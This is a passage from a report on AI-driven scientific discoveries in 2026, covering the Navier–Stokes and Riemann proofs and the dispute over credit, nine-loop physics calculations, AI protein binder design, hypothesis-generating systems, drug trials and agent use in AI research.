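2. Staff also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that a blowup can occur with no outside force.
3. This convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
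4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. On 5 September, a group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started.
6. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

To solve Navier–Stokes, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars. Dan Roberts, another OpenAI researcher, compared the staff to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

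People chose the target, noticed which line of work was promising and carried ideas between groups. But they didn't have to know which ideas would work, and much of their work was management, which another agent could plausibly take over.

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is in Lean, so anyone can check it without relying on OpenAI's word. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes this as the most important part of the release. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one in the Clay problem. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

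### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Alpöge had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had spent about a year working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, with help from AI models, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. By 22 August they had a proof checked in Lean. They wanted time to make it readable, but published early because they had learned OpenAI knew about their work.

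Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem only after hearing of their progress. Willison (2026) quotes his account in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, so he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and "did not get an answer".

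OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours prompted its effort. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic strategy and both teams could have taken it from them. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI began training the new model 13 days after the breakthrough, so the drafts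 could have been in its training data. An outside audit of that data would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

The two sides also disagreed about how much people had helped the model. Buckmaster says, in a passage of his statement quoted on Hacker News, that Bubeck had told Alpöge the result took "very little human input". During a call, Buckmaster learned that a whole team had worked on it and that even the prompt he had seen was written with Codex. OpenAI's published account is consistent with this.

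Other complaints are about OpenAI's conduct. Willison reports that the company offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but ruled out Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. According to Gizmodo, Bubeck later apologised for asking Buckmaster a question that had sounded like a threat, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises what may be the most lasting question for other scientists, whether they can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished research.

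All of this affects how much the proof shows about what AI can do unaided, but not whether the proof is correct. Working unaided is one of the conditions for an AI discovery, and OpenAI's Euler proof may be better evidence on that point than the more famous proof that followed it. The Euler proof involved about a hundredth as many agents, and it solved a version of the problem with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved.

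### Hundreds of smaller results

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of results from the same internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, after consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

The collection covered 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems the model tried. Professional mathematicians had not solved these problems, and Leech and colleagues consider at least three of them to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40.

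Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, the kind of result a program like AlphaEvolve might find by searching. The average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000, whereas OpenAI had spent millions on Navier–Stokes a month earlier.

These results were checked less completely than the famous proofs. Only 42% came with a full Lean certificate, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't judge how much people contributed to the rest.

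### The proofs of October and November

A wave can focus sharply at one moment, as light does behind a lens. The local smoothing conjecture is about how much smoother the wave becomes when averaged over a short period. OpenAI says its models found a proof of the conjecture on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day. 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the result holds in every dimension and also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

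The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Human mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely assumed. Suppose someone must set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, cleverer methods could reduce the exponent by some factor, but the time needed would always grow exponentially. Many published arguments that a task can't be done quickly depended on this assumption, so researchers will have to revisit them. Such problems may still be hard, since the time needed could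 grow faster than any polynomial.

In early November, Physical Superintelligence's system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about data, for most random inputs, with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider described the result in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson wrote on his blog that human experts had already gone through and understood the proof.

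The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim about prime numbers. A known formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number *x*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error grows no faster than about √*x* times the logarithm of *x*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is a million, so the error would be small relative to the number of primes.

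Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is more famous than the Navier–Stokes result but is weaker evidence of AI autonomy, because an expert guided the mathematics itself.

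Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note in which, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), he also says the method extends to the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet shared a formal paper. The next day, Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that more than 175,000 modules of the code had passed formal checks, including by two independent verifiers. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization endorsed Alpöge's proof of the original hypothesis that same day. They could do so without reading all 17 million lines because they only needed to examine the statement and confirm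 that the code proved it without hidden assumptions.

Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the mathematician Sophie Huiberts called them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means finding the best choice when the goal and the limits are linear, for example when a factory wants the most profit from fixed supplies. The known efficient methods could take more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits, but the number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on how many variables and limits there are.

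The possible choices in such a problem form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners. OpenAI's disproof means that some shapes have corners connected only by very long paths. The simplex method, in use since the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along edges, so on such shapes it may need a very large number of steps.

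### Why mathematics came first

A correct proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. AI companies make use of this in training. As The Straits Times explains, a model can work through thousands of problems by trial and error, with automatic feedback on which methods led to the right answer.

The second is in the search for new results, because a system can make a huge number of attempts and discard the failures. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a computer needs a minute to check each attempt, it can check 1,000 in about 17 hours. If each check is an experiment that takes a week, and the laboratory can run only one at a time, checking 1,000 takes about 19 years. The system that relies on the laboratory will produce far fewer discoveries, even if its attempts are equally good.

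Checking a proof can take little compute, but there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. Barkeshli and colleagues show how to make the search smaller. If there are ten possible moves at each step, a proof 20 steps long is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences. Searching forwards from the assumptions and backwards from the conclusion until the two meet covers only about 2 × 10¹⁰. Planning a few intermediate goals first can reduce the work further. A model that is good at picking out promising moves also skips most of the options at each step, and this may be where language models have improved on older theorem-proving programs.

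Good definitions help even more. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a finding that the longest proof in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, takes up about 600 lines but would need around 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in Lean's most basic terms. The proof can be this short because mathematicians invented concepts that pack a lot of reasoning into a few words. The AI systems of 2026 started with that library of concepts, so their speed partly reflects centuries of human work.

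Automatic checking also lets people accept a proof before anyone understands it. Buckmaster wrote that the first proof Alpöge sent him from a language model was "the most horrendous I have ever read", yet Lean later verified their result. In November, Quanta Magazine's series *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to translate ordinary proofs into Lean was changing the field. As this translation becomes easier, more of the difficulty for mathematicians will lie in understanding proofs and less in checking them.

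### What people still do

Barkeshli and colleagues proposed two final tests of mathematical discovery. One is to solve an open problem, such as a famous conjecture, and the other is to find a new concept that helps solve such problems or opens up many new directions. AI passed the first test repeatedly in 2026. None of the famous proofs clearly passes the second, though one of them may contain an idea whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

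They also listed ten criteria for an autonomous mathematical discoverer. Several concern finding proofs, which AI now does well. Others require the system to propose its own theorems and definitions, pick out the few that are most interesting, give reasons for its choice and develop a research programme. The results in the table provide little evidence about these abilities, because people had posed all the problems, most of them decades earlier. The agent swarms run by Gusev and Bernal Neira chose their own problems, but specialists haven't yet judged whether those were good choices.

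AI has also started to help judge which problems are important. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, and that the ranking reflects AI systems' judgments of importance. Mathematicians may agree with much of it, since the systems learned from mathematicians' writing. A harder test would be whether an AI can correctly identify a neglected question as important.

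Mathematicians disagree about what the past few months mean for them. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" and asked for serious, unhurried discussion of what to do next. In his view, the event that Buzzard was still waiting for in June had arrived by September. Fefferman was thrilled to see the problem solved. Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel the loss of "a principal guiding light", but that he saw the beginning of something far greater across science.

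Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, is more worried. He says that mathematicians learn from the effort of solving a problem, and that letting AI do it is like having a machine lift weights for you at the gym. The danger seems to vary among the November proofs. Experts soon understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, so they may have got much of the benefit without the effort of finding it. The Riemann proof may take years to absorb, and students who want to learn from it must start with 17 million lines of code.

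Barkeshli and colleagues expect human mathematics to flourish even if AI becomes arbitrarily powerful. They argue that there is too much mathematics for any number of agents to explore, so people will always find directions that AI hasn't explored. That is probably true, but those directions may not be important. To measure AI's contribution to theory, they suggest tracking how often people later use concepts that an AI discovered. Such a record could take years to accumulate, so forecasters who regard theory-building as the real threshold may not know that AI has crossed it until long afterwards.

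## Discoveries in biology, medicine and physics

AI produced mathematical results quickly in 2026 partly because computers could check them. Most scientific results cannot be checked this way. Physicists may need a decade to extend one calculation by a few steps, biologists have to make a molecule before they can test it, and doctors have to wait to see whether patients improve. AI systems have contributed to all three fields, but they have achieved less without people where checks take longer.

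### A nine-loop calculation

Many results in theoretical physics, like those in mathematics, need no experiment. In February 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* described a new formula for how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter under certain conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured the formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Physicists had long assumed that the quantity the formula gives was zero.

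Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. He therefore preferred evidence from a problem that was hard because of the amount of computing it seemed to need. On 7 August, he challenged AI companies in a blog post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), writing that they would impress him if an AI solved one of his old field's big outstanding problems with the computing power an academic can get.

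The field studies scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Adding corrections called loops makes the predictions more exact, but the work typically grows exponentially or faster with each loop. One of von Hippel's problems was the amplitude for six particles at nine loops in planar N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, a simplified model on which physicists try out new methods. A group led by Lance Dixon, of Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory, had extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

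By the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic had told von Hippel that Claude had completed a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that the physicists gave a publicly available model, Fable 5.1, a one-sentence description of the problem. After that they only asked for a progress report every few hours, and Claude ran for several days.

Claude used a method called bootstrapping, which Dixon and others had developed. Physicists who use it don't calculate the answer directly. They write down every form it could take, then use physical rules to eliminate the wrong ones. In a toy version, suppose the answer must have the form *f*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*:

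- The answer is the same for *x* and −*x*, so *b* = 0.
- It is zero when *x* = 1, so *a* = −*c*.
- It is 2 when *x* = 0, so *c* = 2 and *a* = −2.

Only 2 − 2*x*² is left. That answer has two nonzero coefficients, while the nine-loop answer has more than 100,000. Claude calculated the nine-loop coefficients by two independent methods, which agreed on every one, and Dixon then verified the result. Each method cost about $1,000 to $2,000.

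In 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel calls Claude's calculation much easier than a Millennium Prize problem, because earlier papers had set out a clear recipe. He had expected an AI to need a new technique to avoid using an enormous amount of computing, but Claude didn't need one. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid von Hippel for a guest post about the calculation, and he hasn't seen the logs of Claude's work. But since the model was public, other physicists can try similar problems and will soon find out if Anthropic exaggerated.

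People supplied the decisive idea, so the calculation falls short of an AI discovery. For forecasters, it is more useful as evidence of what such work costs. Von Hippel doubts that Anthropic could have done it six months earlier, and now a physicist with $1,000 to spare can attempt something similar. His rule of thumb on 4gravitons is that if you can't solve a problem but think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could, AI probably can too. He doesn't think quantum gravity is that kind of problem, because physicists disagree about which unwelcome assumptions to accept, and technical skill won't settle that.

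AI also still needs help finding questions worth answering. Early in 2026, physics professor Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through a research calculation. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts (Schwartz, 2026, *Vibe physics*). He then let Claude look for problems that suited it. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), he reports that Claude found uses for the same kinds of exact calculation in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until Schwartz brought in specialists who knew which questions mattered in their fields.

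### Designing proteins that bind

Nobody can be sure that a newly designed protein works until a laboratory has made and tested it, which takes weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both used such laboratory tests in 2026 to evaluate their models on binders, small proteins designed to attach to a particular target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target and then blocking it, activating it or delivering something to it.

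Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign against 15 targets. The company's staff chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. They then left Claude to work in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with no further scientific guidance. For each target, Claude did the following:

1. It chose where on the target the binder should attach.
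2. It ran publicly available design programs to generate shapes and sequences.
3. It improved the designs over several rounds on the computer.
4. It selected designs that looked likely to bind, stay soluble and be easy for cells to produce.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets.

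Adaptyv had already run design competitions for some of the same targets, so Claude's designs can be compared with people's. One target was RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy certain other proteins. In the competition, 3.7% of entries bound to it, compared with 40% of the designs from Claude Mythos Preview when it worked on one target at a time. Claude's top-ranked design also beat the winning entry, which is stronger evidence because the average over all entries includes the weak ones. But Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on a high-end processor for each target, and many entrants may have had far less.

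Success varied widely by target. None of 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, a large, flexible bacterial protein whose smooth surface has few places for a binder to attach. Claude Opus 4.8 made binders for TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A forecast based only on the two models' general ability would have favored Mythos Preview.

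OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and code. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would support the fit.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of new protein binders, but specialist models supplied the sequences and screened the candidates, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Onava, a protein company, tested 322 designs against five targets in the laboratory and found that 35 bound. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) shows that 18 of the 35 bound to a single target, IL-17A, and only one bound to TrkA.

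| Who or what designed the binders | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| RFdiffusion, a specialist model, in its original paper | 19% |
| Typical campaigns, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |
| GPT-6.2, with specialist models for sequences and screening | 10.9% |

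These rates can't be used to rank the models because, although four of OpenAI's five targets were also in Anthropic's campaign, Claude was free to use specialist programs for the shapes too. Anthropic's result shows that an agent can do the work of the expert who operates the tools, while OpenAI's shows that a general model can replace one of the tools, though not yet the best one. OpenAI's result is better evidence that skill in reasoning and coding carries over to biology.

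OpenAI's models did better when they started from a molecule that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

### Why a binder is not yet a drug

A binding test shows that two molecules stick together, and biologists describe how tightly with a number called the dissociation constant, *K*. If there is plenty of binder, at concentration *C*, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is:

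*C* / (*C* + *K*)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a *K* of 10 nanomolar occupies half of its target molecules, while one with a *K* of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 1%. A patient would need a much higher dose of the weaker binder, with more risk of side effects. Anthropic counts a *K* below 10 nanomolar as high affinity, and Claude reached that level for at least six of the 15 targets.

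Even a tight binder may not be useful. It might attach to a part of the target that plays no role in the disease, or stick to healthy proteins as well. It might also break down too quickly, provoke the immune system or never reach the right tissue. oaoage lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety as properties to test later. Anthropic points out that small binders are not a standard type of drug, and that even for standard types, finding a high-affinity binder is only the first step.

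A binder is also closer to an invention than a discovery. It is a new object that may be useful even if biologists learn nothing from it about how the target works. Anthropic's enzyme finding has the opposite weakness, since Claude noticed something in nature that nobody yet knows how to use.

Computer benchmarks measure an even earlier stage of developing a medicine. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But when describing its earlier work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that such scores often have limited value for protein models, because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein. The internal model's lead is therefore a reason to run more laboratory tests, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as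 a substitute for them.

### Systems that propose hypotheses

Protein design starts after someone has chosen a target. Other AI systems work on the earlier question of what causes a disease or what might treat it.

In February 2025, Google introduced Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question they had spent years answering in the laboratory. Its top suggestion matched their unpublished conclusion. Because they had already finished the experiments, they could check the suggestion without waiting for new ones. But they had also published a related paper in 2023 that contained an important part of the answer, so Co-Scientist had less to work out than it first seemed.

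Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also used the results of new experiments. FutureHouse's researchers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the data, proposed a second round of tests and arrived at ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Most of the ideas came from Robin. The evidence came from cells, so it didn't show that ripasudil would help patients.

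*An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist, an open-source system described in Nature Medicine in November. After a scientist defines the question, OpenScientist searches the literature, forms hypotheses, analyses data and reports its findings, doing in minutes what Roberts and colleagues say takes people months. Specialists judged it on five case studies. In one, it built a model that predicts survival from blood proteins, and the model also worked on a group of patients whose data was not used to build it. In another, it proposed a mechanism linking tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, to a change in the acidity of the compartments where cells break down waste.

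Existing patient records were enough to test the survival model, so OpenScientist could have tried and discarded many versions in an afternoon. Records can also make the proposed mechanism more plausible, but biologists would have to alter living cells to find out whether one change causes the other.

Stanford University's Biomni covers more of the routine work. Moran explains in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* that its developers built it because biomedical data are growing exponentially while discovery is getting slower and more expensive. A language model breaks each request into steps, and Biomni carries them out without a preset template. 张 reports that it matched experts' accuracy in less time on several benchmarks, and that its five case studies ranged from analysing wearable-sensor data to writing laboratory protocols. The developers want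 it to free scientists for creative work, but they acknowledge that they have tested it on only a small part of biomedicine.

### Where the loop stalls

Scientists rarely get a hypothesis right the first time. They test it, revise it in light of the result and test it again, and a system that does all of this is said to close the loop. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, finds that laboratories have confirmed several hypotheses from AI systems, but that evidence of the full loop is still often anecdotal. Each project described above left part of it to people:

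| Project | What people did | What AI did | How people checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine loops | Chose the problem and developed the method | Carried out the calculation in two ways | Dixon verified it |
| Anthropic's binders | Chose the targets, wrote the prompt and ran the laboratory tests | Produced and selected the designs | One round of binding tests |
| OpenAI's binders | Set the tasks and ran the laboratory tests | Designed shapes, with specialist models for the rest | One round of binding tests |
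| Robin | Chose the disease and ran the experiments | Proposed drugs, analysed data and revised its proposals | Two rounds of tests on cells |
| OpenScientist | Defined the questions | Formed hypotheses and analysed data | Expert review and unseen patient data |

Robin came closest to a closed loop between hypothesis and experiment, but it completed only two rounds, while FunSearch needed about a million to find a better packing rule. Zitnik describes biomedical tests as "slow, costly, and partially informative", and the last problem may matter as much as the first two.

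Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses and ten are true. If each is tested with an experiment that detects 80% of true hypotheses but wrongly supports 5% of false ones, the results will support eight true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the positive results are right. Testing those hypotheses again with a second, independent experiment with the same error rates raises that share to about 72%, but takes more time. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so one check is enough.

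By the same arithmetic, if 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true instead of ten, about 64% of the positive results would be right after a single experiment. Choosing better hypotheses would save nearly a whole round of testing, but current agents are weakest at that kind of judgement.

Anthropic's campaign had a sixteenth target, which the company left out of its results because the target protein clumped together and stuck to other molecules. No amount of reasoning about the data would have revealed whether Claude's designs for it were good or bad. A system that learns from experiments also has to recognise when a failure was caused by the test itself.

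AI can shorten some of the waiting in laboratory work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to confirm what they have made and how pure it is. Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure was 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, though its staff spent only about two minutes processing each spectrum by hand. Most of the delay was therefore queueing, which an AI that is always available can remove.

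Robots can take over some of the physical work, as the robot Adam did in 2009. In October 2026, Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* covered a newer system that designs and runs its own experiments. But a robot can't make cells divide faster. The quickest gains are likely in fields where experiments take minutes and people cause most of the delay.

In Zitnik's account, scientists would choose the experiments, while AI would keep comparing hypotheses with new results and record which hypothesis each experiment tested. Forecasters could also use this record to count how many revisions an AI made before it reached a correct answer and how often a person stepped in.

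### From a candidate to an approved drug

Rentosertib shows how much work remains after AI has designed a drug. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months and nominated the candidate in early 2021.

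In June 2025, Insilico and its collaborators published the results of a trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The trial mainly tested safety, and each of these two groups had fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

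On 9 September 2026, Insilico announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that regulators usually require before approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years, until late 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. The drug could still fail in Phase 3, as pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, did in 2023 after promising results in a mid-sized trial.

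If rentosertib succeeds on that schedule, it will have taken 10 or 11 years, about a seventh of it spent finding the candidate. An AI that found the candidate instantly would have brought approval forward by only 18 months. To save more time, AI would have to improve the trials, or produce drugs that work so well that small trials are enough, as Amodei hopes.

According to a November report in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to eight within a decade. Each drug would then arrive 1.5 times as fast, whereas Amodei forecasts a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery. Both forecasts could be right, because companies can develop many drugs at once. The number of new medicines could rise much more than the speed of developing each one, until companies ran short of patients and hospitals for their trials.

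### One threshold or several

Separate thresholds for biology, medicine and physics would be an improvement on a single date for science, but they would still group together very different kinds of work. The nine-loop calculation has more in common with a proof than with an experiment at a particle collider. OpenScientist's survival model has more in common with that calculation than with a drug trial. It would be more useful to set thresholds by what it takes to check a result:

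- **A calculation or existing data.** AI has crossed this threshold for some problems with a known method, sometimes for a few thousand dollars.
- **One laboratory test.** For many targets, AI can now design binders at least as well as the people who enter competitions, though some targets still defeat it.
- **A series of experiments, each depending on the last.** Robin managed two rounds with people doing the laboratory work. No system described here has carried out a long series alone and reached an important result.
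- **A trial in patients.** Rentosertib is the first drug from generative AI to get as far as Phase 3, and nobody knows yet whether it works.

These thresholds call for different responses. Cheap binder design is a reason to decide who may use the most capable biological models, whereas a large supply of good drug candidates would be a reason to expand hospitals' capacity to run trials. A health ministry that waited for a single announcement of "AI discovery in medicine" would probably decide on model access too late and expand trial capacity too early.

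Forecasters would learn most from a threshold that requires a series of experiments. METR's time horizons come largely from software tasks, so they provide little evidence of how an agent copes with ambiguous results that arrive weeks apart. A good forecasting question would be when an AI system will choose and revise at least ten successive rounds of experiments without scientific guidance, and identify a biological mechanism that an independent laboratory then confirms.

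Outside an emergency like COVID-19, almost any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is already in human trials. Forecasters can therefore list the candidates that AI helped to find and estimate each one's chances of approval, with little need to extrapolate from AI's abilities.

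## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies do most of their research in private, so outsiders who want to know whether AI is speeding it up have to rely largely on what the companies publish or let others inspect. Some observers expect AI's growing role in this research to bring a rapid acceleration, while others, as Toner and colleagues report, see a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already used. Both groups would expect AI to write more code, but they disagree about whether new models will improve faster as a result. The speed of improvement is therefore more useful to measure than the amount of code AI writes, though it is also harder to measure.

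### What agents do at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on how researchers use agents come from OpenAI. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the human total. At customer prices, the median researcher's agent use cost more than $600 a day, and that of the top tenth cost more than $7,000.

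Kahn overstated the first figure by describing it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI counted how long agents ran, including agents that other agents had started. The figure comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who leaves three agents looking for the same bug all day adds three agent-workdays to the total, even if none of them finds it.

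The number of experiments is a more relevant measure. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI's researchers also asked one another for technical help less often. Several teams had held office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team stopped because so few people came and it had other improvements to work on.

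OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

The agents became more reliable between January and July, but they still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and that had a clear outcome. Agents would probably do worse on research as a whole, since researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to do badly.

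### Why activity is not progress

Among programmers in general, AI has increased activity much more than finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) covers a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks in the case against a single threshold, explains how such a gap can arise. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project ten times faster, so that *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10. The whole project then speeds up by:

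1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

If AI did 80% of a project's work ten times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days would take 28. People would spend 20 of those days on the part that AI hadn't changed, which would grow from 20% of the project's time to 71%. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project could go no more than five times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

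The law also roughly fits the programmers' results. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding took 36% of the work behind each release, making it 2.8 times faster would speed up releases by 30%, the increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. Since 180% was their highest figure, this shows only that the two numbers can be reconciled.

The share *p* in the formula is the fraction of research time a task took before AI sped it up. Forecasters can easily overstate the speedup by using the share of code that AI writes today, which may be much higher. If coding took 30% of a company's research time, AI that wrote nearly all the code at ten times the old speed would make research only about 1.4 times as fast.

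The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same order. When code takes less effort to write, researchers may run useful experiments they would once have skipped, which would make the true gain larger. They may also have to spend hours checking code they didn't write, which would reduce the gain. Counts of agents or lines of code don't measure either effect.

### The pace of progress at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

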